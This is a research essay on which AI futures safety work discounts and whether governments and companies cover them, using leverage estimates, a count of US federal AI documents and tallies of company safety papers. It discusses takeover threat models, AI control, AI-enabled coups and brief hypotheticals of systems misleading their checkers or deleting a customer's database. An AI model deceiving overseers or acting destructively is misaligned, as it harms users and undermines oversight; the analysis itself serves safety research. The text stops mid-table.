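# Who covers the AI futures that safety researchers discount

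## The futures that get discounted, and the claim that others will handle them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train today's systems on large amounts of data and feedback rather than writing out the behaviour line by line, and the training objective usually captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. The difficulty may grow as systems improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy from one of the leading AI companies, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster sees a novice's bad moves at once but a novice has little hope of seeing a grandmaster's.

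Many safety researchers worry most about AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain power over humanity that people cannot take back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, systems would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and be deployed in a way that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

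Researchers have to choose projects without knowing which future will arrive. Some people in AI safety choose by asking both how likely a future is and how much their work would improve the outcome if it came. This approach, called leverage-minded safety work here, leans towards futures in which powerful AI comes soon and alignment is hard but solvable. It gives less weight to futures in which the transition is slow, alignment turns out to be easy, or humans do most of the harm, partly on the grounds that others will handle them.

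### Three discounted futures

In a slow world, AI transforms society over many years and institutions have time to react. An insurance company might hand claims to AI systems in 2029, underwriting in 2034 and most of its management by 2043, while parliament passes a law on automated dismissal, finds it faulty and rewrites it twice. The computer scientist Narayanan expects something like this in *AI as Normal Technology*. He thinks the transformative effects will take decades, and advises policymakers to improve resilience and help the technology spread.

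"Slow" can describe either timelines or takeoff. Timelines measure how long it will be until AI reaches some threshold, such as doing all AI research without people. Takeoff is the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Long timelines and slow takeoff probably go together, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, because if each improvement is difficult and expensive, powerful AI arrives late and progress also speeds up less once it arrives. But AI could still arrive late and then take off within a few weeks, which would not be a slow world in the sense that matters for institutions.

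In an easy-alignment world, ordinary commercial methods are enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A company trains a model by having people rate its answers, and two years later trains a far stronger one in much the same way. Both do as asked, and no AI system ever resists correction. But the company's customers lay off half their clerks, and the countries with the most chips begin dictating terms to the rest. Anthropic called futures of this kind "optimistic scenarios". Their main remaining dangers are toxic output, deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic judged that the stakes of its own work were much lower in these scenarios, and aimed its research mainly at "intermediate" ones, in which catastrophe is possible but a focused effort can prevent it.

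In a misuse-dominated world, the main harm comes from people who use AI to do damage or seize power. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders AI systems to run the surveillance, the drones and the ministries, because the officers and officials who used to run them would have refused. The systems are perfectly aligned with the president, so they comply. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators have so far relied on other people to stay in office. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, so the companies and governments expected to deal with the problem may be led by the people causing it.

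The three futures can occur together. A world where AI develops slowly may well also be one where alignment is easy and people cause the harm. Someone who discounts each separately may ignore a combination that is quite probable.

### Leverage and probability

Leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular future came about. Multiplying it by the probability of that future gives the expected value of the effort. For example, a year's work on a future with a 10% chance might do five units of good if that future came about, while the same year on a future with a 40% chance might do one. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.4 units, so the work on the less likely future is worth more.

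Trevor Levin, writing in Multiplier in June 2026, applied this calculation to a forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Levin assumed that work is three times as effective if those decisions come before 2029 as it is if they come in 2029–2036, and one third as effective if they come after 2036.

| When the decisions fall | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after weighting |
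|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The multipliers alone move the years after 2036 from the largest share to the smallest. Levin says they may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from a survey that asked a slightly different question. They also rest in part on the belief that many more people, including world leaders, will be working on the problem by then. That belief matters quite a lot to the result, because if the last multiplier were 1, the years after 2036 would have a 31% share, close to the 35% for the years before 2029.

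A single multiplier hides what goes into it. Forethought takes it apart for three cases, in which AI systems do all AI research and development by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) or 2045 (long). Write *p* for the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *V* for the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If a future under AI takeover counts as worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*, the area of a rectangle, and there are two ways to enlarge it:

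- Takeover impact is Δ*p* × *V*: the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by how good the future would be by default.
- Trajectory impact is *p* × Δ*V*: the improvement in futures without takeover, multiplied by the chance of getting one. Preventing a coup carried out with AI belongs here, and so does keeping public reasoning in good order.

People who argue about timelines tend to look only at Δ*p*, which favors short timelines because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. But averting a takeover is worth more if the surviving world goes on to do something good. Taylor and MacAskill each tried to estimate how good that world would be by default. They multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling almost everything, that no other catastrophe strikes, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that those people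 succeed in thinking their values through and in bargaining with others.

Taylor's figures come to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, a ratio of 1.29. MacAskill's come to 0.044 and 0.068, a ratio of 1.54. Hence Forethought's estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. The main drag on the 2027 figure is the danger of extreme power concentration during a very fast takeoff. By 2045 the value falls again, to 0.14 and 0.043, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's have more influence. (Taylor's own four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, a slip that leaves the comparison of 2027 with 2035 alone.)

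Somebody choosing a career who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.5 points. A researcher who already knows the field and can start tomorrow might well be able to do that, and Forethought thinks such people should keep focusing on short timelines. Funders probably can't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on longer timelines, around 2045.

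The division into two kinds of impact is worth keeping, but the 30–50% figure is not very reliable. The two authors agree on the ratio but differ four- or fivefold on the level, largely because Taylor thinks people with good enough values have a 57% chance of holding power in the 2027 case, while MacAskill puts it at 16%. Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses", and both authors say that doing the exercise on another day could have reversed the ranking of short and medium timelines.

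### The claim that others will do the work

Forethought gives two reasons why one more person would reduce takeover risk by less in 2035 than in 2027. There may be less risk left to remove, and more people will be working to remove it. On longer timelines, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have had years to notice takeover risk and increase their spending before the critical period starts. A slower takeoff gives them more time to mobilise once it has started, and better understanding makes their spending more effective. The world is then more likely to deal adequately with the risk, whether or not today's AI safety community takes part.

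In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists the same idea first among his reasons for acting on short timelines. He calls it neglectedness, effective altruists' usual term for how little effort a problem gets relative to its size. He reasons that if powerful AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety, so each of them contributes more.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument about the speed of takeoff in 2014, before today's AI systems existed. If AI took years or decades to go from near-human ability to far beyond it, they reasoned, researchers would see what kind of system they were dealing with, and their work might become several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society until safety work had as much support as work on climate change, or more. The total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. They concluded that safety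 research should generally concentrate on fast takeoff, since an extra hour of work counts for more when few hours are being worked in total.

That is a forecast about how much safety work will be done, and it could come true without the risk falling much. Climate change has had decades of attention and very large budgets, but the planet is still warming. Hundreds of times more safety work would help a great deal if it went to the right problems, but rather less if most of it went into conferences, disclosure forms and research on outdated models. Leaving a future to others would be justified by coverage, meaning work by another community that would reduce the risk in that future.

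The claim about worlds where alignment is easy takes a slightly different form. A 2022 prediction was that industry would do much of the alignment work itself, because companies need products that behave. Anthropic wrote that AI labs, academia and civil society would have to do significant amounts of research on the harms that remain once alignment is solved. This is a statement of need, and nothing in the optimistic scenario guarantees that somebody will do the research.

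Forethought roughly ranks the kinds of misuse by how much help to expect from others. More warning should improve the response most on problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. Catastrophes such as pandemics and great-power war rank first, followed by concentration of power, damage to the way societies form beliefs, and the corruption of human values. Hardly anyone wants an engineered pandemic, but a person trying to seize power wants to succeed and may control the army. If this ranking is right, "misuse" is too broad a category to hand over to others as a whole.

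The case for short timelines does not rest on neglectedness alone. Delaney adds that people can act more effectively on a future that resembles the present, since they know roughly which companies, techniques and governments will be involved. Somebody who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to sit in unusually fast scenarios. And it is easier to start on short timelines and switch to a longer plan than to do the reverse. On the other side he lists these:

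- Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later.
- Some work succeeds only through many steps in sequence, or through growth that compounds.
- A later US administration may be more open to AI safety regulation than the present one.
- People who think catastrophe very likely may find that most of the worlds they can still save are slow ones.
- The very best futures may need a long preparation.

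Delaney tentatively favors the 30th percentile, the date by which one gives powerful AI a 30% chance of having arrived. That would be some time in 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast for fully automated AI research, which Levin uses. If the belief that others will handle slow worlds proved false, three of Delaney's four reasons for focusing on short timelines would still stand, so the discount on slow worlds would shrink but not disappear.

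### Work that latecomers cannot do

Most of the objections to this argument come from people who make it. Forethought points out that some work for long timelines loses value with every year of delay. Outreach to school and university students, support for junior politicians who may hold important offices a decade later, and building an AI safety community in China all take a long time to produce results. Delaney qualifies his own point about switching later for the same reason, since nobody can build a movement by rushing in the final year. A 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project had already sorted work on existential risk by when it does the most good, and it listed setting a field's direction, improving one's own abilities and growing the field as things to do early.

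This limits what latecomers can achieve, even in large numbers. A government that starts in 2034 can fund a thousand researchers, but they will lack the ten years of groundwork that would have helped them decide what to study. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post made a related objection that whoever starts first on slow takeoff may shape how society approaches it, and that slow takeoff may be probable enough for this to outweigh the fact that it is not neglected. Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied that the choice depends on relative leverage combined with likelihood. They had also written that assuming a fast takeoff is reasonable when choosing technical research but a mistake when choosing overall strategy, because strategy can change how fast the takeoff is.

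Levin partly answers this in Multiplier by separating flexible investments, such as a master's degree, from research aimed specifically at distant scenarios. The degree stays useful if AI arrives late. The research is less neglected, and it is also hard to target because researchers have to guess at a situation that may look nothing like the present. This argument seems right for much technical work on particular systems. It is weaker for work on durable institutions, since courts, legislatures and central banks will probably still exist in 2040.

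Toby Ord returned to the question twelve years after the takeoff post, in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026). He accepts that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. But his median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he cannot rule out that it arrives within nine months. He therefore wants a portfolio in which different people specialise in different horizons, and he worries about everyone making the same bet. An argument that relies on other people's effort is especially vulnerable to this, because if every group leaves the slow world to the others, nobody works on it.

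### Five tests of coverage

Whether others are handling a possible AI future is partly an empirical question, and having published something about it is not enough to show that they are. The five tests used here were devised for this report and are not established in the literature. A street drain that backs up every autumn and floods the cellars illustrates how a problem can pass some of the tests and fail others.

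| Test | What it asks of a community | The residents | The council's roads department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Does it study the risk? | Yes, they have photographs | Yes, it logs the complaints |
| Mandate | May it act on the risk? | No, the drain is public property | Yes |
| Means | Can it act? | No, they have buckets | Yes, it has crews and diggers |
| Incentive | Does it gain by acting? | Yes | Barely, since busier roads bring louder complaints |
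| Foresight | Does it plan for a much bigger version of the problem? | No | No, it sizes pipes by past rainfall |

The street passes four of the five tests when the answers are pooled, but the cellars still flood because the only people who can dig would gain almost nothing from it. Passes in different communities add up only if something connects those communities, such as an election, a lawsuit or a neighbour who keeps raising the problem. Even a repaired drain would overflow in a storm bigger than anyone has designed for. In AI, the equivalent of that storm is a system much stronger than today's, and a community can do excellent work on current systems without any plan for a stronger one.

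The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect problems on every test. Some institutions don't yet understand how large the advances in general-purpose AI are, and others struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with them. Developers keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves. Liability is unclear when responsibility is split among the developer of a model, the builder of an application and the firm that uses it. Harms also cross borders more easily than legal authority does. Companies have little reason to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and those that spend heavily on prevention may fall behind rivals that don't.

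Extra years would help with some of this. Attention should grow as the effects of AI become visible, and money and expertise can follow. The argument for coverage is right about these improvements. Extra years would do much less to change incentives, because a harm that falls on outsiders in 2027 will still fall on outsiders in 2040 unless someone changes the law. They may not improve foresight either, because legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also raise performance by using more computing power while the model works out its answer, which a training threshold does not count.

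## What US federal AI documents cover

Attention is the easiest of the five tests to apply to a government, because governments publish most of what they propose. The US federal government is a sensible place to start because it has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI companies and includes two of the communities that might handle the discounted futures, the security agencies and the competition regulators.

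*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 federal documents on AI discuss each of 24 risks, and how many do so in any detail.

### How the counting worked

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Arnold, Schiff and colleagues built at Purdue University and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* describes the archive. It includes most federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, most executive orders on AI from the same years, and a selection of agency papers. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major step, such as a bill's introduction or passage into law, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

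The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose makers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each document and gave it a score for each risk:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk.
- 2, or "minimal coverage", if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measure against it.
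- 3, or "good coverage", if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Only discussion of the risk itself is supposed to count. A bill that creates an AI oversight board should get a 1 for "governance failure" unless it also explains how oversight might fail.

Hung and colleagues then calculate each risk's breadth, the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3, and its depth, the share of those documents that score 3. If 100 documents mention a risk and 20 of them cover it in detail, its breadth is 14.6% and its depth is 20%.

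According to CSET, researchers chose the model after a fairly small trial that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the classification, has since found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a text uses governance language, so the counts are more likely to be too high than too low. The count is probably most inflated for "governance failure", which the model marked as covered in 267 documents. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on this category's high ranking because the model did not interpret the category well enough.

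### Plenty on security, very little on power

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage | Share of 684 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 5.4% | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 1.5% | 26.3% |
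| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.1% | 11.1% |

"AI system security" means weaknesses that let an attacker break into or manipulate an AI system. It has the greatest breadth of the 24 risks, but 259 of those 332 documents give it only a few sentences. Three other risks appear in more than 30% of the documents: governance failure, unreliable performance, and races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. No risk has a depth above 50%, and more than half of the risks have a depth below a third.

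"Power centralization" means that whoever owns or controls powerful AI accumulates power and wealth. Of the 684 documents, 663 do not mention it, and one describes measures against it in detail. No document discusses in detail the "devaluation of human effort", where AI output undermines economic and social systems that rely on human work. "Multi-agent risks" arise when many AI systems interact and, for example, collude or set off a chain of failures. AI companies and academics have begun to run experiments on these risks, but Congress has hardly addressed them. No document mentions the welfare of AI systems.

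The figures for cyberattacks and weapons are uncertain because Hung and colleagues' appendix prints the description of this risk under the name of fraud and scams, and vice versa. Cyberattacks and weapons have 112 mentions and 48 documents with good coverage if the names are right, or 160 and 62 (23.4% and 9.1% of the total) if the descriptions are. The descriptions may well be the better guide, because their numbering matches the original taxonomy. Cyberattacks and weapons rank above discrimination either way.

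Hung and colleagues suggest that social and economic risks are covered so poorly because legislators find it easier to write detailed rules where a regulatory category already exists, as it does for privacy and computer security. Questions about who should gain and who should lose are harder to agree on. This explanation is plausible, but Congress has been passing laws on monopolies since 1890 and on wages since the 1930s, so it already has categories for power and jobs. Another possibility is that the relevant laws exist but don't mention AI.

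### General laws, secret papers and dead bills

AGORA normally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, so its counts omit antitrust law, labor law and unemployment insurance, which all bear on power centralization or jobs. Multi-agent risks have no comparable body of older law, since even who is responsible for an AI agent's contracts is still unsettled. The low count for multi-agent risks (nine documents) is therefore better evidence of neglect than the low count for power centralization (21).

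The true figures for weapons and cyberattacks may also be higher because some national security papers are classified and can't be in a public archive. Producing documents is only part of what security agencies do about misuse.

The count also gives every document the same weight, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a law in force. One enacted text, a section of a flood-forecasting act, sets up research fellowships in hydrology and lists AI among the topics fellows might study. It counts as much as a presidential order on AI. The count excludes state laws, which might fill some of the gaps.

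A score of 3 means only that a document describes measures in detail, not that they protect anyone. Some documents direct an agency to draw up a roadmap for monitoring security weaknesses but include no criteria for judging the result. Others call for several departments to coordinate without specifying which of them is responsible. A separate paper, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored policies against categories of risk and gave its top mark only to provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2% of the scores were top marks, and almost all of those went to two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

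In April 2026 the MIT group behind the federal study, working with CSET, extended its map to more than 1,000 documents, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced. The five risks that the fewest documents cover are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. System security, reliability, privacy and transparency are among the most covered. These results agree closely with the federal ones, as expected, because the wider map draws on the same archive and the same model, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that most of its documents are American. The wider map therefore adds little evidence about how other countries divide their attention.

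### What 272 experts expected

Counting documents cannot show how much attention a risk deserves, so Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 AI experts on the same 24 risks as a benchmark. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk.

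Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

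| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures | Federal documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% | 48 (or 62) |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 41 |

("Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states.)

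Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. There are good reasons to doubt numbers this high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good track record. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they counted only disasters that kill around 800 million people.

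The threshold for a catastrophe is also low enough to include a $100 billion loss in which nobody died, though Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) led with a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions. In a comment on Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would be much different if the question had covered all causes and not just AI. If not, he suggested, people may be associating AI with risks that it has not increased. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into a near-certainty of disaster, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

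The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but small differences in rank are unreliable. The 95% interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and overlaps with those of the risks ranked near it. Results were similar on a second question, which let all the experts, whatever their specialty, pick up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralization was chosen by 23.5%, second to cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8%. Of the 684 federal documents, only one covers power centralization in detail.

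Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Two documents have good coverage of environmental harm, seven of inequality and one of power centralization, so at most ten cover any of the three well. The experts rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks.

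### The case of finance

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, from 1 to 5, and Hung and colleagues looked for sectors where vulnerability is high and federal attention low. Finance and insurance had the largest gap. It got a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks, but for each of the taxonomy's seven groups of risks, fewer than 30% of the relevant documents mention finance. For fraud and scams the figure is 20%. (The confusion over names affects this number as well, so it may really describe documents on cyberattacks.)

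To measure the gap, they convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then subtract the share of documents on the risk that mention the sector. Finance has a rating of 5 for fraud and appears in 20% of the documents on fraud, so its gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. To get one score per sector, they square the 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version replaces the share with the square root of share times depth, adjusted so that a shallow mention still counts. Finance and health care have the worst scores on that version.

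The subtraction is odd, as the paper acknowledges. A sector rated 5 would have a gap of zero only if every document on the risk mentioned it, but a law on toxic chatbot output doesn't need a clause on insurance. The paper therefore uses the scores to rank sectors, not to measure missing regulation.

Even the ranking doesn't prove that finance is neglected. Banks and insurers already operate under extensive general rules on fraud, lending and risk, which AGORA leaves out because they aren't about AI. These rules may not cover some new problems, such as lending decisions that nobody can explain or algorithms that manipulate a market, but somebody would have to read them to find out. It may also be relevant that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert survey and reviewed its design, although it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

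### Attention to the three discounted futures

Of these futures, misuse gets the most attention. Three misuse categories (cyberattacks and weapons, fraud, and disinformation and surveillance) each appear in more than a hundred documents, and dozens of documents cover each one in detail. But these are mostly crimes by outsiders. A sitting president's AI-enabled coup does not fit neatly into any of the 24 categories. The closest are surveillance, which is counted together with disinformation and propaganda and appears in 130 documents, and power centralization, which appears in 21. Federal documents thus seem to cover misuse most when the culprit is a hacker or fraudster and least when it is someone already in power.

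The risks most typical of the slow world get much less coverage. They are inequality and poorer jobs, the devaluation of human effort, and the loss of human agency as people hand decisions over to AI. Loss of agency is the best covered of the three, with 64 mentions and good coverage in 16 documents. Few federal AI documents are about these risks, but the counts leave out work done elsewhere. Economists study the effects on jobs, for example, and general labor law applies to them too. If the argument for leaving slow worlds to others is right, attention should grow over time. Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents without giving yearly figures, so their study can't test this.

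Of the dangers that Anthropic expected to remain if alignment proved easy, the documents cover misuse extensively and automation very little. Only 38 documents mention toxic output, but 17 of them discuss it in detail, the deepest coverage of any risk.

The same number of documents, 38, mention AI pursuing its own goals, the risk that leverage-minded safety work focuses on. Two fewer mention inequality and job quality, and just over half as many mention power centralization. Federal AI documents alone give no reason to think that misalignment is the neglected problem and that the other two are being handled well.

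## AI companies and the worlds where alignment is easy

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment. If a customer asks an AI agent to tidy up a database and the agent deletes it, the customer will probably switch to another company. In worlds where alignment is easy, the work companies do to avoid losing customers would solve it. But since nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, companies might fix every problem they can see and wrongly conclude that alignment was easy.

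### What companies would fix unprompted

In April 2022, an AI safety researcher predicted that industry would do much of the alignment work itself, but only if takeoff was slow. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems spread through the economy first and go wrong in ways that cost money, so companies put their own engineers on the problem. In a fast takeoff, AI matters little to the economy until shortly before it becomes dangerous. In that case, takeover risk never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, and the people who worry about it have to do most of the research.

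Safety researchers who expect a slow takeoff should try to guess what engineers at AI companies will miss. One researcher came to think that some of the safety community's ideas would occur to anyone. For example, a company whose AI writes reports too long for people to check will eventually ask another AI to help check them. It may also have two AI systems argue and let a person judge. Early papers on these methods were still useful because they explored how far the methods could go, while companies might stop at the simple versions.

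One reply was that companies only fix problems that somebody complains about. When Facebook optimized its news feed for clicks and users disliked the result, it had a reason to change the feed. An echo chamber lasts longer because each user enjoys their own feed, though other people notice and object. If nobody notices a harm or traces it to the feed, nobody complains. Training AI on human ratings could similarly remove the faults that raters catch and leave, or even reward, the ones they miss. Takeover risk would then look no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

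The person who made the prediction replied that people would notice anyway. Most machine-learning researchers already agreed that the feed was optimizing for something its users did not quite want, and they knew this partly from using it. Wide use of AI trained on human ratings would make its faults familiar too, and a few small disasters would add to the concern. The objection is about faults that don't show up in everyday use, which this reply doesn't cover, so both sides may be right.

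Other commenters doubted that industry's work would transfer to new systems or arrive in time. An engineer can fix a self-driving car's behavior with a thousand special-case patches, but none of them helps with the next kind of machine. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research takes eleven, a slow takeoff doesn't help, and hiring more researchers may not shorten the eleven years by much. These objections are mainly reasons to doubt that alignment is easy, because if it were, the patches would be good enough.

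### Legible problems

In November 2025 another safety researcher argued that work on "legible" safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, may have little value or even do harm. They are unlikely to deploy a system while these problems look unsolved, but may well deploy one without solving "illegible" problems, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot.

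Suppose a company won't release a system until it stops giving out bomb recipes. The system also has a subtle tendency to mislead the people who check its work, and nobody at the company understands this tendency yet. A researcher who fixes the first problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to find the second. According to the argument, it would be better to work on the second problem, and making it legible to the company would be almost as good as solving it, because the company would then hold back the release. After that, the researcher should move on to another problem that is still poorly understood.

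People raised several objections:

- Some legible problems come first. Researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge.
- The argument faults good work because other people will react badly to it. It might be better to change how they react. (The author replied that the same defence would excuse work on making AI more capable.)
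- The lost time may matter less than the methods. One critic thought that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example.
- The idea may not be new. Some safety researchers already chose projects by asking what a well-meaning company would still be missing when it was about to deploy a very powerful system.

The argument also depends on companies holding back releases until the legible problems look solved, which they often don't do. Chatbots went on sale while they were still visibly making up facts, and some known faults have led to lawsuits. If a company would have released the system anyway, fixing a legible problem improves the product without bringing the release forward. The argument is therefore strongest for problems serious enough to stop a release, and weak for everyday ones.

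In a 2023 online discussion of Anthropic's strategy, one of the company's researchers made nearly the opposite case. The researcher argued that effort seemed to yield the most progress in relatively optimistic worlds, where it might raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. Averaged together, views inside the company gave roughly equal weight to every level of alignment difficulty, from easy to impossible. If a third of the probability lies in the optimistic worlds, a ten-point gain there adds about three points overall. Simple methods also help with studying harder worlds, because researchers need to have a method before they can find out how it fails.

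This is a leverage argument, but it favors the easier worlds, because working on a high risk is pointless if no available work would reduce it. Critics replied that the same actions can help in one world and hurt in another. For example, a company that builds ever stronger systems to learn from them does little damage if alignment is easy, but may do a great deal if alignment is nearly impossible.

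### What companies publish

If the 2022 prediction is right, companies should publish a lot of research on faults that annoy customers and little on other faults. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the single category that fitted it best.

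| Approach | What it involves | Papers | Expected interest from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better ways for people to steer training, even when outputs are hard to judge | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness | Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Stays high |
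| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI with stronger guarantees | 2 | Stays low |
| Model organisms | Building small misaligned systems to study | 1 | Stays low |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Grows somewhat |
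| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays low |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. The last column comes from an analysis of three commercial incentives: whether the research improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation, or makes its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three. It makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful, and may help keep their output within the law. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that bring benefits soon and leave speculative ones, such as debate between AI systems, for later.

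Deliberately building a deceptive model, by contrast, brings bad publicity, might invite regulation, and could be used in court as proof that the company knew of a danger. When several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear which company is at fault, so each has less reason to prevent such failures. Research on fundamentally new kinds of AI takes a long time and doesn't improve current products. Delaney and colleagues concluded that these three areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded them.

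The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reason not to publish research on resisting attacks, since attackers could read it. The zero for multi-agent safety understates DeepMind's work, because some relevant papers fell outside the search. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. That forecast has held up so far, as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on control.

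Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at what happens after a product is released. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper by each institution's share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

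They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasive". Only 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) matched, compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety.

| Topic | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
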